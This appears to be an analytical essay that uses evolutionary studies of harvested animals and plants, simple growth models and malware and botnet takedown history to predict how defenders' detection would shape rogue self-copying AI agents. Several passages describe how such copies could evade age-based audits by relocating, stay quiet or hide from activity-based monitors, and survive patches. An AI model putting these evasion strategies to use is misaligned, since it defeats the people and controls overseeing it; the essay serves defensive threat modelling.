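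The silverside experiment is better known but less relevant to the timing of reproduction. Conover and Munch (2002) bred six populations from about 100 fish per generation, and removed large fish, small fish or fish chosen at random. By the fifth generation, the randomly culled fish weighed 3.5 grams at 190 days, halfway between the other two groups. Conover and Munch warned that fishery management plans ignored this kind of evolution, according to Stony Brook University's *a fish eye view of management through an evolutionary lens* (2002). But silversides live for about a year, and the researchers assumed that every fish was mature at the cull. The experiment therefore shows that growth can evolve quickly under selective killing, but not whether the fish would also have started breeding earlier.

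Killing juvenile soil mites led to earlier maturity and killing adults led to later maturity, the opposite of what Gadgil and Bossert's predictions might suggest. This may be because the researchers chose which mites to kill by their stage of life. A mite that matured sooner spent less time exposed to a juvenile cull, while one that matured later put off the danger of an adult cull. Renneville and colleagues note that some theory also predicts this result. That reasoning does not explain the fruit flies, which developed faster although the extra deaths fell on adults. Both of the mites' responses were also smaller than a shift towards later maturity that appeared in every treatment, which the experimenters attributed to crowding in captivity.

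Culling large animals also lowers population density, and the two changes can select for different traits. Lyberger (2021), in *Effects of size selection versus density dependence on life histories*, separated their effects in water fleas. Removing large individuals selected for slower juvenile growth and a larger size at maturity, while low density selected for lower reproductive output. The larger size at maturity is surprising because theory usually predicts that culling large animals selects for maturing at a smaller size.

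Some populations hardly respond at all. Renneville and colleagues bred from about 12 per cent of their medaka in each generation. When they kept the largest, the fish evolved to be 22.0 millimetres long at 75 days, compared with 20.5 in the randomly chosen line. When they kept the smallest, body size did not change. Selection for small size was only about half as strong, and there was only one line of each kind, but Renneville and colleagues think the main reason was that the population had little capacity to evolve a smaller size.

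The zebrafish experiment also shows what can happen after a cull ends. *The evolutionary legacy of size-selective harvesting extends from genes to populations* (2015) reports that fish from the lines that lost their large members put more into reproduction and were less bold. A model in the same paper suggests that these changes helped the population grow while the harvest continued but slowed its recovery afterwards. At the end of the harvest, these fish were on average 4.9 millimetres shorter than the others. *Fisheries-induced life-history changes recover in experimentally harvested fish populations* (2024) reports that ten generations later, they were no longer significantly smaller than fish from the lines that had lost their small members. Both groups were still slightly smaller than the randomly culled fish.

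Animals can also change when they reproduce without evolving, and a threat can make them delay. In spring-fed streams in Oklahoma, the snail *Physella virgata* usually starts to reproduce at about three and a half months, when it is 4 millimetres long. Crayfish eating snails nearby release a chemical cue into the water, and snails that detect it grow quickly and hardly reproduce until they reach about 10 millimetres, at eight months. This delay makes sense if crayfish mainly eat small snails. An AI agent that noticed takedowns of newly installed copies might likewise secure its own position before making more.

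### Three kinds of detection

The invented fast and slow lineages can show how much the stage of removal matters. As before, fast copies take one day to set up and then make 0.5 copies a day, and slow copies take five days and then make 1.5 a day. Machines are plentiful, and defenders remove copies at μ = 0.3 per day, but only during the stage in question. Each row gives the equation for the growth rate r, where a is the set-up time in days and B is the copying rate per day.

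| When defenders remove copies | Equation | r, fast | r, slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | B e^(−ra) = r | 0.352 | 0.313 |
| At every age | B e^(−(r + μ)a) = r + μ | 0.052 | 0.013 |
| Only during set-up | B e^(−(r + μ)a) = r | 0.280 | 0.155 |
| From the age of three days | Given below | 0.263 | 0.130 |
| Only once copying begins | B e^(−ra) = r + μ | 0.136 | 0.214 |

Removal from the age of three days needs two equations, because fast copies are already copying by then and slow ones are not. For the fast lineage,

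B (e^(−ra) − e^(−3r)) / r + B e^(−3r) / (r + μ) = 1,

where the first term counts the copies made before day three and the second those made afterwards. For the slow lineage,

B e^(−ra − μ(a − 3)) = r + μ.

If removal happens during set-up, a copy can be taken down at any time until it is fully established. Slow copies are exposed to this risk for five days and fast ones for only one, so the ratio of fast copies to slow ones doubles every five or six days, instead of every 18 days without removal.

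Removal that starts on day three resembles an audit that catches long-running intruders. By then an average fast copy has already made one copy, while 45 per cent of slow copies are removed between day three and day five, before they have made any. The fast lineage's lead in growth rate is again more than three times what it would be without removal. Later audits would matter much less, because most new copies in a fast-growing lineage have young parents. If audits started at day ten, the fast lineage's lead would be just under 0.05 per day, compared with just under 0.04 without any removal.

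An agent could evade this kind of audit in a way that no animal could. The audit measures how long a program has been on a machine, so the agent could start a copy on another machine every two days and shut down the original.

Removal favours the slow lineage only if it begins when a copy starts copying itself. An example is a monitor that ignores a quiet program but can detect one that keeps scanning for targets or sending out large files. In this case, every copy completes its set-up and then lasts 3.3 days on average. In that time a fast copy makes about 1.7 others and a slow one makes five. The slow lineage overtakes the fast one once the removal rate passes about 0.105 per day, and a rate of 0.5 per day would stop the fast lineage from growing.

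That result depends on each day of copying being equally dangerous, however many copies an agent makes that day. An alarm might instead have a fixed chance of catching an agent each time it makes a copy. If that chance were one in five, agents in both lineages would make five copies on average before removal. The fast lineage would then win, growing at 0.278 per day against 0.214, because it would make its five copies sooner after starting up. (If the copying rate could also evolve, agents might copy less often to avoid notice.) To predict a network monitor's effect, defenders would need to know whether it responds to the number of copies made or the time spent making them.

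### Why an alarm at installation can favour either lineage

Gadgil and Bossert predicted that deaths among the young would favour delayed reproduction, yet removing copies during set-up favours the fast lineage. The two results are compatible because slow copies stay "young" for longer and so face more danger before they can reproduce.

The dangerous part of installation might instead last equally long for both lineages. For example, moving a large model onto a server is conspicuous, but it need not take a slow copy longer than a fast one. The slow copy might spend the other four days of its set-up quietly securing its access. Suppose defenders can catch copies only on their first day, when both lineages are moving their models. If defenders remove more than about 28 per cent of new copies, the slow lineage grows faster than the fast one. If they remove half, the slow lineage grows at 0.233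 per day and the fast lineage at 0.204.

The slow lineage does better because it goes through this dangerous day less often. Without removal, parents make copies at an average age of about four days in the fast lineage and about eight days in the slow one. Losing half of each generation therefore reduces the fast lineage's daily growth more.

An alarm at installation could thus favour a lineage that did its noisy work quickly and then waited before copying itself. The water fleas did something similar when Edley and Law removed the small ones, growing quickly through the dangerous sizes but maturing later. A defender who measured only the time from installation to first copy might think such a lineage had simply slowed down.

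### When the survival of new copies is unpredictable

So far each removal rate has stayed the same from day to day. Garth Murphy, a fisheries biologist, argued in 1968 that a variable environment could favour a longer life. The theoretical ecologist Lamont Cole had found that breeding once maintained a population essentially as well as breeding repeatedly, but Murphy doubted this because of the history of the Pacific sardine. According to an obituary published by CalCOFI, a Californian fisheries research programme, he reasoned that sardines had evolved to breed repeatedly, and to live long after maturity, because their environment varied. If nearly all the young die in some years, a fish that breeds only once may leave no surviving young, while one that breeds over many years is likely to breed in at least one good year.

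Biologists now call this bet-hedging. Suppose a "one-burst" copy makes six copies in a month and then stops. A "lasting" copy makes two each month and has a 60 per cent chance of still running at the end of the month. Good and bad months are equally common and hard to predict. Half of new copies survive in a good month, but only one in 20 survives in a bad month. The table shows how much each population multiplies.

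| | Good month | Bad month | Average of the two | One good and one bad month together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-burst | 3.0 | 0.3 | 1.65 | 0.90 |
| Lasting | 1.6 | 0.7 | 1.15 | 1.12 |

If every month were average, the one-burst lineage would grow much faster. But growth multiplies from month to month, so a very bad month can more than cancel the gain from a good one. After six good months and six bad ones, in any order, 100 one-burst copies would become about 53, and 100 lasting copies would become about 197.

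Rogue copies could face this kind of risk if they all used the same security flaw to break into new machines. Once defenders patched it, nearly every new copy would fail until an agent found another flaw, but copies on machines that nobody had checked could keep running. Longer-lived copies would keep the lineage going until new copies could succeed again.

Murphy's argument holds only if bad luck strikes many new copies at the same time. If each copy survived or failed independently, good and bad luck would average out across a large lineage, and the one-burst copies would keep their advantage. Established copies must also be fairly safe, because an unexpected sweep that removed mainly older copies would destroy the reserve that a lasting lineage relies on.

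## When does removal favour hiding over speed?

In the examples so far, defenders removed copies at random or at a particular age or stage, so a copy could change its odds only by changing its timetable. Real defenders look for signs of a rogue agent, so a copy that shows fewer signs should last longer. Heavier removal can then favour copies that are hard to find, even if they copy themselves more slowly.

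Biologists call mortality condition-dependent when individuals in poor condition are more likely to die. A frost that kills weak plants and spares strong ones is an example. Evadable removal is broader, because it can also depend on what a copy does and where it runs.

### Nematodes killed at random and nematodes killed by heat

In *The worm that lived*, Chen and Maklakov (2013) describe an experiment they published a year earlier on the small roundworm *Caenorhabditis remanei*. They kept eight populations at a high death rate and eight at a low one. They killed worms haphazardly in half of the populations and with heat in the other half, using a severe shock for the high death rate and a mild one for the low rate. Mitteldorf (2013), who supports a rival theory of ageing, gives the high rate as 85 per cent in the blog post *The Declining Force of Natural Selection*.

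After 12 generations of killing, Chen and Maklakov left the worms alone for a couple of weeks so that any direct effects of the treatment could fade, then compared their lifespans. Worms from the high-death populations had evolved shorter lives than worms from the low-death ones when the deaths were random, but longer lives when heat caused them.

Worms had no way to survive the random killing, but heat-resistant worms could survive the heat. The share that survived a heat shock rose between the second and seventh generations, especially in the high-death populations. Heat-resistant worms also tended to live longer in safe conditions. That link need not hold for every danger, since Chen and Maklakov note that resistance to only some kinds of stress goes with a long life. A danger that can be evaded favours traits that help evade it, and the effect on lifespan depends on what else those traits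 do.

The result for haphazard killing can probably be reconciled with the proof that random deaths favour neither fast lives nor slow ones, because that proof applies to deaths that are random with respect to age. The worms had their first heat shock no earlier than the fourth day of adulthood, and the haphazard killing presumably followed the same schedule. If so, the extra deaths were random with respect to the worms' condition but were all among adults, which theory expects to favour a faster life.

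Chen and Maklakov had expected the long-lived worms to have fewer young in exchange for their toughness, but females from the severe heat treatment had slightly more than females from the populations where deaths were few and random. The trade-offs appeared in other traits. Chen, Spagopoulou and Maklakov (2016), in *Evolution of male age-specific reproduction under differential risks and causes of death*, revived frozen worms from the same experiment and found that males from the heated populations reproduced less, both early in life and overall. The females grew more slowly as juveniles. In software, the equivalent of slower growth would be a longer set-up time, which an investigator who counted only the copies each agent made could easily miss.

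A danger can also become easier or harder to evade as an individual ages. Chen and Maklakov describe a model by Williams and Day (not the Williams of the 1957 paper) in which ageing makes an animal more vulnerable to a hazard such as a predator. Increasing the hazard then strengthens selection against the ageing that causes the vulnerability. The model's most common outcome is slower ageing early in life and faster ageing later, which is roughly what the guppies' escape speeds suggested. If software copies became more noticeable the longer they ran, heavier detection might likewise favour copies that stayed inconspicuous while they did most of their copying.

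Some predators give their prey little chance to evade them. Mites swallow nematodes whole, and Chen and Maklakov think the mites probably take worms in good and bad condition alike. Whether a defender resembles the mites or the heat depends on how it finds its targets.

### When copying attracts attention

A worm can't avoid the heat by keeping still, but a rogue copy might avoid notice by doing less of whatever gives it away. If copying gives it away, it has to choose between making more copies and lasting longer.

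An invented model can show how that choice responds to detection. Let c be a copy's activity, measured in attempts to copy itself per day, and let β be the average number of new copies per attempt. Defenders remove some copies at a rate μ0 that no trait can change. They also detect copies through their activity and remove them at a rate Dc², where D stands for detection effort. The growth rate is

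r(c) = βc − μ0 − Dc².

In the model, the risk of removal rises with the square of a copy's activity, so a copy twice as active runs four times the risk. That might happen if defenders compared each machine with its normal behaviour and paid most attention to the largest departures. The model leaves out set-up time and assumes that machines are plentiful.

As activity increases, the gain from each further attempt stays the same while the added risk keeps growing. Growth is fastest where the two are equal, at β = 2Dc. The best level of activity is therefore

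c* = β/(2D).

Doubling the detection effort halves it. The unavoidable removal rate μ0 does not affect it, as with any random removal in a freely growing population. The table uses β = 0.5 and μ0 = 0.1.

| Detection effort, D | Best activity (attempts per day) | New copies per day | Removal through detection, per day | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.525 |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.213 |
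| 0.4 | 0.625 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.056 |

Selection for quieter copies could be strong. If defenders doubled D from 0.1 to 0.2, a lineage that still made 2.5 attempts a day would shrink at 0.1 per day, while one that made 1.25 would grow at 0.213. The ratio of quiet copies to busy ones would double about every two days.

Once the lineage has adapted to the quadrupling of D, its growth rate is almost nine-tenths lower. Defenders also remove a smaller share of the running copies each day than before, even though they are trying harder, so anyone who judged the campaign by that share would think it was failing.

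Crowding makes the unavoidable removals matter again. If it cuts every lineage's copying by the same proportion, what counts is lifetime output,

R0 = βc / (μ0 + Dc²),

and the best activity is √(μ0/D). With D and μ0 both at 0.1, that is one attempt a day instead of 2.5. Doubling D reduces the best activity by 29 per cent, while doubling μ0 raises it by 41 per cent. In a crowded population, then, random deletions favour busier copies and activity-based detection favours quieter ones.

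All of this depends on risk rising faster than activity. If each attempt carries the same risk D of removal, however many attempts a copy makes, the equation for free growth becomes

r(c) = (β − D)c − μ0.

The best policy is then either to copy as fast as possible or to make no attempts at all. Copying as fast as possible is best if β is larger than D, because each extra attempt adds more copies than it loses. If D is larger, the lineage does best by lying dormant. It still shrinks at the rate μ0, so dormancy can only be useful if conditions later improve.

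An alarm of this kind would not make copies quieter until its detection rate crossed the threshold. Palisade's Qwen3.6-27B succeeded in 33 per cent of its attempts, so defenders would have to catch it in more than a third of them before copying stopped being worthwhile. Palisade's third-generation copies succeeded in only 6 per cent, so catching one attempt in 16 would be enough.

Risk could also rise steeply at first and then level off, because once a copy is active enough to be noticed, more activity may not lead defenders to find it much sooner. Moderate activity can then be the worst option, since it carries most of the risk but brings only part of the gain. Selection would push copies towards either very low activity or the highest they could manage. To predict whether a detection system would make copies quieter, defenders would need to know how risk changes with activity, and nobody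 has published that relationship for AI agents.

### Elk that move and elk that stay out of sight

Hunting can remove the more active animals from a population. Ciuti and colleagues (2012), in *Human selection of elk behavioural traits in a landscape of fear*, tracked elk in Alberta by satellite and compared those that hunters shot with those that survived the season. Among 45 two-year-old males, those shot had moved more and spent more time in the open. They had already been moving more before the season began, so the difference was not just a reaction to being hunted.

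Elk were more likely to meet a hunter near roads, on flatter ground and at weekends. In these conditions, the elk that were later shot moved even more, while the survivors moved less and avoided open areas.

Ciuti and colleagues also followed 77 females aged two to 19. Among those aged nine or younger, hunters again tended to shoot the ones that moved faster. Every female older than nine moved slowly, kept out of the open and survived.

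Old female elk could be cautious because hunters had already killed the bold ones, or because the survivors had learned caution. Thurfjell, Ciuti and Boyce (2017), in *Learning from the mistakes of others*, separated these explanations by following 49 females for two to five years each. Individual elk moved less as they aged and used forest and steep ground more, especially near roads. Selection alone would not explain this, because it would make old elk more cautious than young ones without changing any individual. Thurfjell and colleagues conclude that both selection and learning contributed.

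Neither study measured whether elk inherit caution or how many calves cautious elk have. They show which animals hunters remove, which is only one of the steps needed for evolution. They are also a reason not to assume that a rogue lineage has evolved just because it has gone quiet.

The best behaviour also depends on the weapon. According to Scientific American's *Rifle Hunters Shape Elk Evolution*, speed and boldness helped elk when people hunted with spears, whereas rifles favour shy animals. A rifle hunter in Alberta can shoot effectively from up to 300 metres, while a bow hunter usually waits until the animal is within 40. Thurfjell and colleagues found that the elk behaved differently towards the two kinds of hunter. An elk can outrun a hunter on foot, but running across open ground makes it visible from far away.

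For a rogue lineage, outrunning defenders would mean making new copies before defenders remove the existing ones. The lineage could grow this way even if each copy were easy to find. This would work against a defender who takes days to act on each discovery, but less well if copying also brings the defender sooner.

### When hiding uses up resources

An elk hides partly by moving less. An organism can also hide by putting resources into concealment, which leaves fewer for reproduction.

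In a second invented model, a copy spends a share h of its resources on concealment and the rest on copying. It would make b copies a day if it spent nothing on concealment. Here D is the rate at which defenders would detect and remove a copy that made no effort to hide, and k measures how well concealment works. The growth rate is

r = b(1 − h) − μ0 − D·e^(−kh).

The first small amount of concealment costs copying at a rate b and prevents removals at a rate Dk, so hiding pays only if Dk is greater than b. Each further amount prevents fewer removals than the last. The best share is

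h* = ln(Dk/b) / k.

With b = 0.5, k = 5 and μ0 = 0.1, the results are:

| D | Best share for concealment, h* | New copies per day | Removal through detection, per day | r | r without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.35 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.2 | 0.14 | 0.43 | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.20 |
| 0.4 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.16 | 0 |

When D doubles from 0.05 to 0.1, the best share for concealment stays at zero. Each further doubling raises it by about 0.14. The unavoidable removal rate again does not affect the best share.

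Once hiding benefits the copies, the rate of removal through detection stays at b/k, or 0.1 per day, however much effort defenders add, because the copies hide just well enough to offset it. The extra effort still slows the lineage's growth, because the copies reproduce more slowly when they hide. At D = 0.4 they copy 28 per cent more slowly than copies that don't hide, and their lineage grows about half as fast as it did at D = 0.1. But stopping its growth would take a D of about 2, five times the level that stops a lineage that doesn't hide.

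Here a slower pace of life is a side effect of hiding, because the copies have moved resources from copying into concealment. An investigator who saw only the drop in copying might wrongly conclude that takedowns had favoured copies that spread their reproduction over a longer life.

Fast copiers have more to lose by hiding. If a lineage could make one copy a day instead of 0.5, with all else equal, hiding would be the better strategy only if D exceeded 0.2. A moderate level of detection could therefore favour hiding in slow lineages while fast ones kept copying openly.

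Human collectors can apparently cause a species to evolve concealment without meaning to. One example is *Fritillaria delavayi*, a medicinal plant that grows on rocky slopes high in the mountains of south-west China. People have used its bulbs in traditional medicine for more than 2,000 years. A kilogram of bulbs takes more than 3,500 plants and now sells for about $480. The leaves are bright green in some places and grey or brown in others, where they look much like the stones around them.

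Niu, Stevens and Sun, in *Commercial harvesting has driven the evolution of camouflage in an alpine plant*, measured the colours of leaves and rocks at eight sites. They used local herb dealers' records to estimate the share of plants people had collected. Where collection was heavier, the leaves matched the rocks more closely, with a correlation of −0.84 between collection intensity and the difference in colour. Leaves also matched better where the bulbs were easier to dig up. The exception was a population with green leaves on ground that was fairly easy to dig, where few people collected.

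Niu and colleagues tested whether the match makes plants harder to find by asking 542 people to search for them in photographs. People took longer to find the better-camouflaged plants.

The evidence that collectors caused the change is suggestive but indirect. The correlation includes well over a hundred plants, but collection intensity varies only between sites, and dealers' records were available for only seven sites. The records also cover only 2014 to 2019, a short time for a plant that usually takes more than five years to flower. Niu and colleagues found no animals eating the plants today but could not rule out that animals ate them in the past. They suggest testing the idea by reducing the harvest and watching whether the colour changes.

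They did not measure whether the camouflaged plants flower earlier or later than green ones, or how many seeds the camouflaged plants produce. We therefore don't know whether camouflage slows the plant's reproduction, as hiding slows copying in the model.

### When hiding and speed evolve together

Guppies show that heavy predation can be associated with both concealment and fast reproduction. Male guppies have coloured spots. Females generally prefer more colourful males, but predators often kill those males at a higher rate, so the best amount of colour depends on how heavy predation is.

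John Endler tested this in an experiment published in 1980. *Do replicates of independent guppy lineages evolve similarly in a predator-free laboratory* (Gotanda, Pack and colleagues, 2019) reports that he mixed guppies from 18 wild populations for several generations and then placed their descendants in artificial pools. Without dangerous predators, the males became more colourful within six months. Endler also added pike cichlids to some pools and killifish to others. After 14 months, according to a McGraw Hill textbook, the guppies living with cichlids were drab, while those living with killifish or no predator were all brightly coloured.

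Endler also studied the Aripo fish that he had moved above a waterfall in 1976, away from the cichlids. Within two years, they too had become more colourful. (The textbook gives this as 15 generations, but Reznick's figures for the same fish imply only three or four.) The same fish also evolved to mature later, so dull colours and early reproduction occurred together in the water with cichlids, and the transplanted fish evolved away from both.

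The two traits can evolve together because they have different drawbacks. A dull male may attract fewer mates, but his colour doesn't reduce the food a female has for her young. The traits probably also have different causes, since predators directly favour dull colour by catching the brighter males, whereas much of the change in reproduction seems to come from crowding. Pregnancy is closer to the first model, because a large litter slows a female down, so faster reproduction puts her in more danger.

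Changes in colour are not perfectly repeatable. Gotanda and colleagues stocked nine predator-free tanks with ten male and ten female guppies each, taken from one of two rivers or a mix of both. Over a year, male colour generally increased, mostly because black markings grew. Other colours rose in some tanks and fell in others, and the tanks became less alike. They suspect that variable female preferences and chance played a part, since each tank had so few founders. They had no tanks with predators for comparison. Lineages of AI copies that started from a few founders might also respond to the same detection system in different ways.

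In software, concealment could even make faster copying worthwhile. In the first model, with β = 0.5, μ0 = 0.1 and a detection effort of D = 0.2, a copy does best by making 1.25 attempts a day, which produce 0.625 new copies. A new variant might be half as noticeable at any level of activity, but have one attempt in ten spoiled by concealment, so that D is effectively 0.1 and β is 0.45. Its best activity rises to 2.25 attempts a day, which produce just over one new copy, and its growth rate almost doubles, from 0.213 to 0.406 per day. Concealment this effective would lead to faster copying as long as it spoiled fewer than about 29 per cent of attempts.

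Hiding and speed are alternatives if a copy can hide only by doing less, or if hiding takes resources that it would otherwise use for copying. They can increase together if hiding takes few resources and makes each attempt to copy less noticeable. Stronger detection might first favour slow, quiet copies, then faster ones if a less resource-intensive way to hide appeared. Defenders therefore could not assume that a drop in copying after a crackdown would last.

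Some detection methods would favour neither faster nor slower copying. If defenders recognised copies by the model they ran, for example, lineages that ran a different model would gain an advantage whatever their copying schedule. The pace would then change only if the other model happened to copy itself faster or slower.

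## What happened to malware when it was hunted?

Among the things people have spent decades trying to remove, self-copying malware most resembles a rogue AI lineage. Around 2001, its best-known form was the worm that spread across the internet within hours. Later it was the botnet, a remotely controlled network of hijacked machines that can last for years. People wrote these programs, and their reasons for writing them changed over the same period, so heavy removal may not explain this apparent shift from a fast life to a slow one.

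### Worms that outran their defenders

On 19 July 2001, the Code Red worm infected more than 359,000 computers in under 14 hours (Moore, Shannon and claffy, *Code-Red*). Its population doubled every 37 minutes (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *Inside the Slammer Worm*, 2003), about as long as one of Palisade's AI agents needed to make a single copy in the laboratory. The Slammer worm, which appeared in January 2003, at first doubled every 8.5 seconds (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, 2003). It infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 per cent of the vulnerable ones within ten minutes.

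Defenders played little part in ending the Code Red and Slammer outbreaks. On Code Red's first day, owners patched, restarted or disconnected only a few infected machines. Most copies stopped spreading around midnight because they were programmed to stop on a set date. Network operators began to block Slammer within an hour, but by then it had infected nearly every machine it could. Its growth had slowed after about three minutes, long before anyone could respond, because the copies had begun to crowd the network and compete for its capacity.

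Code Red began to spread again on 1 August and reached about 275,000 machines by midnight, roughly a quarter fewer than in the first outbreak. Moore and colleagues think patching explains the difference. In late July, the number of patched machines had grown by only about 1.5 per cent a day, despite heavy news coverage. After the second outbreak, the patched share rose from 32 to 64 per cent. Many owners seem to have acted only once the worm was spreading again.

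On 4 August, an unrelated worm, Code Red II, began to use the same flaw. Restarting a machine removed Code Red but not Code Red II, and each new copy of Code Red II waited a day before it started to spread. The company Arbor Networks later counted three probes from Code Red II for every one from Code Red, although Moore and colleagues expected the ratio to vary widely from place to place. Someone who had only those counts could mistake them for evidence that a short-lived worm had evolved, within weeks, into a sturdier one with a longer set-up time.

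Fast worms became rarer. Rohlf (2024), in *AI Replication*, writes that internet-wide worms were common until the 2010s and gives several reasons for their decline. Security flaws became more valuable to spies and criminals, who could use them to gain access. Software became harder to exploit, owners patched it sooner, and the machines on the internet became less alike. Attackers came to prefer stealth to noisy worms, and defenders got better at detecting and neutralising outbreaks.

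Only some of these reasons involve removing running copies. Patching and sturdier software mainly reduce the number of machines a worm can infect, and the rising value of a security flaw would discourage noisy outbreaks even if nobody cleaned up the infected machines. Rohlf does not estimate how much each reason mattered. Worms could also still spread fast, as WannaCry and NotPetya later did.

### Copies that outlived their operators

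Botnet takedowns often leave the copies running. Defenders usually attack the servers or internet addresses the operators use to send instructions, because cleaning millions of privately owned machines is much harder. The operators lose control, but the software may stay on those machines and even keep spreading.

Conficker, a Windows worm first detected in November 2008, infected millions of computers. Early in 2009, a group of companies and researchers took over or blocked the addresses it contacted for instructions. Despite two lapses that March, they cut most of the botnet off from its operators, who eventually abandoned it. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) tracked the number of infected machines in 62 countries using the machines' attempts to make contact.

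Infections did not peak until around the end of 2010, apparently because the worm had run out of vulnerable machines. They then fell by 37 per cent a year in the median country, a rate that would halve the number of infected machines about every 18 months. Nearly a million machines were still infected after six years.

Conficker's decline was close to exponential, as it would be if every copy faced the same constant risk of removal. Asghari and colleagues found no sign that it declined faster in the several countries that had set up national centres to help people clean their machines. Some internet providers may have ignored the infections because the botnet no longer seemed dangerous, which would have helped Conficker last longer.

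Mozi, a botnet of routers, video recorders and similar devices, appeared in 2019. In late 2023, either its creators or the Chinese authorities sent out an update that replaced the malware with a program meant to shut it down. In *MoZombie*, Mohammed, Smaragdakis and Griffioen found Mozi still spreading about two years later, with no sign that anyone was running it, although many people had described the update as a complete takedown. They identified an average of about 12,500 infected devices a day in 2025. Another team had found about 17,000 in 2022, before the update.

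Half of Mozi infections lasted less than about ten hours, so the population could hold steady only by constantly infecting more devices. The average was much higher, at 49 hours, because a few infections lasted for months. Mohammed and colleagues suggest that these were on devices that people were less likely to clean or disconnect.

That matters for evolution because a copy can't pass its machine on to its offspring. If some copies last longer only because they landed on a neglected router, their descendants don't inherit the advantage, so selection can't act on it. Conficker offers similar evidence. Asghari and colleagues found that between 6 and 15 per cent of the internet addresses with a newer infection, GameoverZeus, also had Conficker, depending on how they matched the records. This is a large overlap given how rare both infections were, and it suggests that some machines were poorly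 protected against malware in general.

### Botnets that people rebuilt

If the operators remain free and keep their code, they can start again even after defenders delete the running copies. Emotet, which criminals used to install other malware, was on an estimated 1.6 million devices when police took over its servers in January 2021, according to NetSec.news, a trade site. On 25 April, the authorities used those servers to uninstall Emotet from infected computers. The Record's *Emotet botnet returns after law enforcement mass-uninstall operation* describes this as effectively wiping out the botnet.

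Duncan's *Emotet Returns* (2021) recorded new Emotet emails on 15 November 2021, after months without any. Somebody was rebuilding the botnet by installing Emotet on machines already infected with the TrickBot malware. ITPro's *Emotet infrastructure has almost doubled since resurgence was confirmed* (2021) reported that the botnet's infrastructure soon almost doubled. By early 2022, Trend Micro's *Bruised but Not Broken* described a significant number of infections with several new variants. Emotet had come back from few or no running copies because people still had the files.

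TrickBot had survived a takedown of its own. In October 2020, Microsoft (2020) obtained a court order against the malware, which had infected more than a million devices since late 2016. Within about a week, Microsoft had disabled 120 of the 128 control servers it had identified (CyberScoop, *TrickBot really is on the run after Microsoft, Cyber Command disruption*). But researchers were already reporting renewed activity (TechTarget, *Microsoft: 94% of Trickbot's infrastructure disabled*). Ladutska, Trafimchuk and colleagues, at the security company Check Point, later counted more than 140,000 victims since the takedown.

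The million is a total built up over four years, the 94 per cent refers to servers, and the 140,000 is a new running total, so these figures do not give a simple before-and-after comparison. Microsoft's *An update on disruption of Trickbot* (2020) also explains that the company wanted to make it harder for the operators to support ransomware attacks before the US elections. A takedown could achieve that short-term aim and still leave a botnet able to recover.

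A strikingly similar botnet replaced Kelihos.B even faster, less than a day after a group of companies shut it down, according to Dark Reading's *Botnet Takedowns Spur Debate Over Effectiveness, Ethics* (2013). Brian Foster, then chief technology officer of the security company Damballa, thought criminals had rebuilt nearly every botnet. He blamed poor cooperation, weak analysis of the malware and the failure to arrest the operators, eWeek reported in *Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says*.

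Arrests sometimes follow a takedown. The Shadowserver Foundation's *News & Insights* records that the foundation and German police stopped a botnet built from the Mirai malware, which had disrupted service for a million German customers, and that a court later convicted the person responsible.

### What the systematic studies found

Takedowns famous for the malware coming back are a poor sample of all takedowns, so a few researchers have tried to measure the results more consistently. In *Beheading Hydras*, Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues (2013) examined three takedowns using records of the domain names computers had looked up. They compared the names defenders had seized with related names they might have missed.

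When Microsoft acted against the first Kelihos botnet in 2011, look-ups of the seized domain names stopped. Nadji and colleagues judge the operation largely a success, though new versions of Kelihos soon appeared. A 2012 operation against malware that used the domain 3322.org was much less complete. The domain names with known links to malware still received about 14 times as many look-ups as those that defenders had redirected.

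Ife, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *Marked for Disruption*, followed three malware operations for a year through download records from 12 million users, and each responded differently:

- Dridex grew throughout a two-month campaign against its servers and did not start to shrink until March 2016. Its operators may have expected the campaign, since police had already arrested one of them.
- Upatre's activity fell sharply after arrests in Moscow in November 2015 of people behind malware that it delivered. In April 2016 it moved to a different set of internet addresses.
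- Dorkbot's downloads hardly changed after its takedown.

Ife and colleagues also summarise a 2015 study by Edwards and colleagues, who modelled the effect of takedowns on spam. Most takedowns had little effect after six weeks, but those in which the authorities seized equipment or other assets tended to work for longer.

A more recent evaluation covers two waves of seizures, in December 2022 and May 2023, of "booters", websites that sell attacks meant to knock other sites offline. Booters are businesses and do not copy themselves, but the results show how much the recovery time depends on what researchers count. According to *Taking Down Booters*, the researchers' summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, more than half of the sites in the first wave returned, typically after about 20 hours, and all those in the second wave returned, typically after 40 hours. But visits to the new sites were 80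 to 90 per cent lower than before. The number of attacks worldwide fell by 20 to 40 per cent after the first wave and recovered in about six weeks, while the second wave had almost no measurable effect on it.

A defender could thus call the first wave a failure after a day, a success after a month and a failure again after two months. For a rogue AI lineage, the number of running copies would be a better measure than whether a name or server has returned, but it would also be harder to get.

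### How long do intruders last?

The botnet studies provide two measures of persistence to set beside the 10-day median that Air and colleagues cite for detecting ordinary intruders.

| Population | Figure | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Intruders in organisations | Median of 10 days before detection | How long undetected intruders last, or how long removal takes after detection |
| Mozi infections | Median of about 10 hours, average of 49 hours | How long a device stays free of Mozi, since a reinfected device counts as a new infection |
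| Conficker | 37 per cent fewer infected machines each year | How long one infection lasts, since new infections partly offset removals |

The 10-day median is probably the least useful figure for judging whether removal favours hiding. The intruders who hide best are never counted, while those who demand a ransom reveal the break-in and shorten the recorded time. A fall in the median could therefore mean that defenders had become quicker or that more criminals had chosen ransom attacks. The median also combines many kinds of intruder, so it can change even if no single kind does.

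These measures differ so widely that no single removal rate could represent malware in the earlier equations. Conficker lasted for years on computers that nobody cleaned. The Mozi population survived even though a typical infection was gone within a day.

### Selection or redesign?

The average number of victims per botnet control server fell from 3,763 in January 2015 to 338 in March, according to ITPro's *Botnets live long and prosper, despite cyber security efforts*. The drop came just after police took down Ramnit, a botnet that had infected 3.2 million computers. Removing Ramnit could have lowered the average by itself, even if all the other botnets stayed the same, so the drop doesn't necessarily mean that takedowns pushed criminals towards smaller networks. Level 3, the company that collected the figures, attributed the drop to the general vigilance of the security community.

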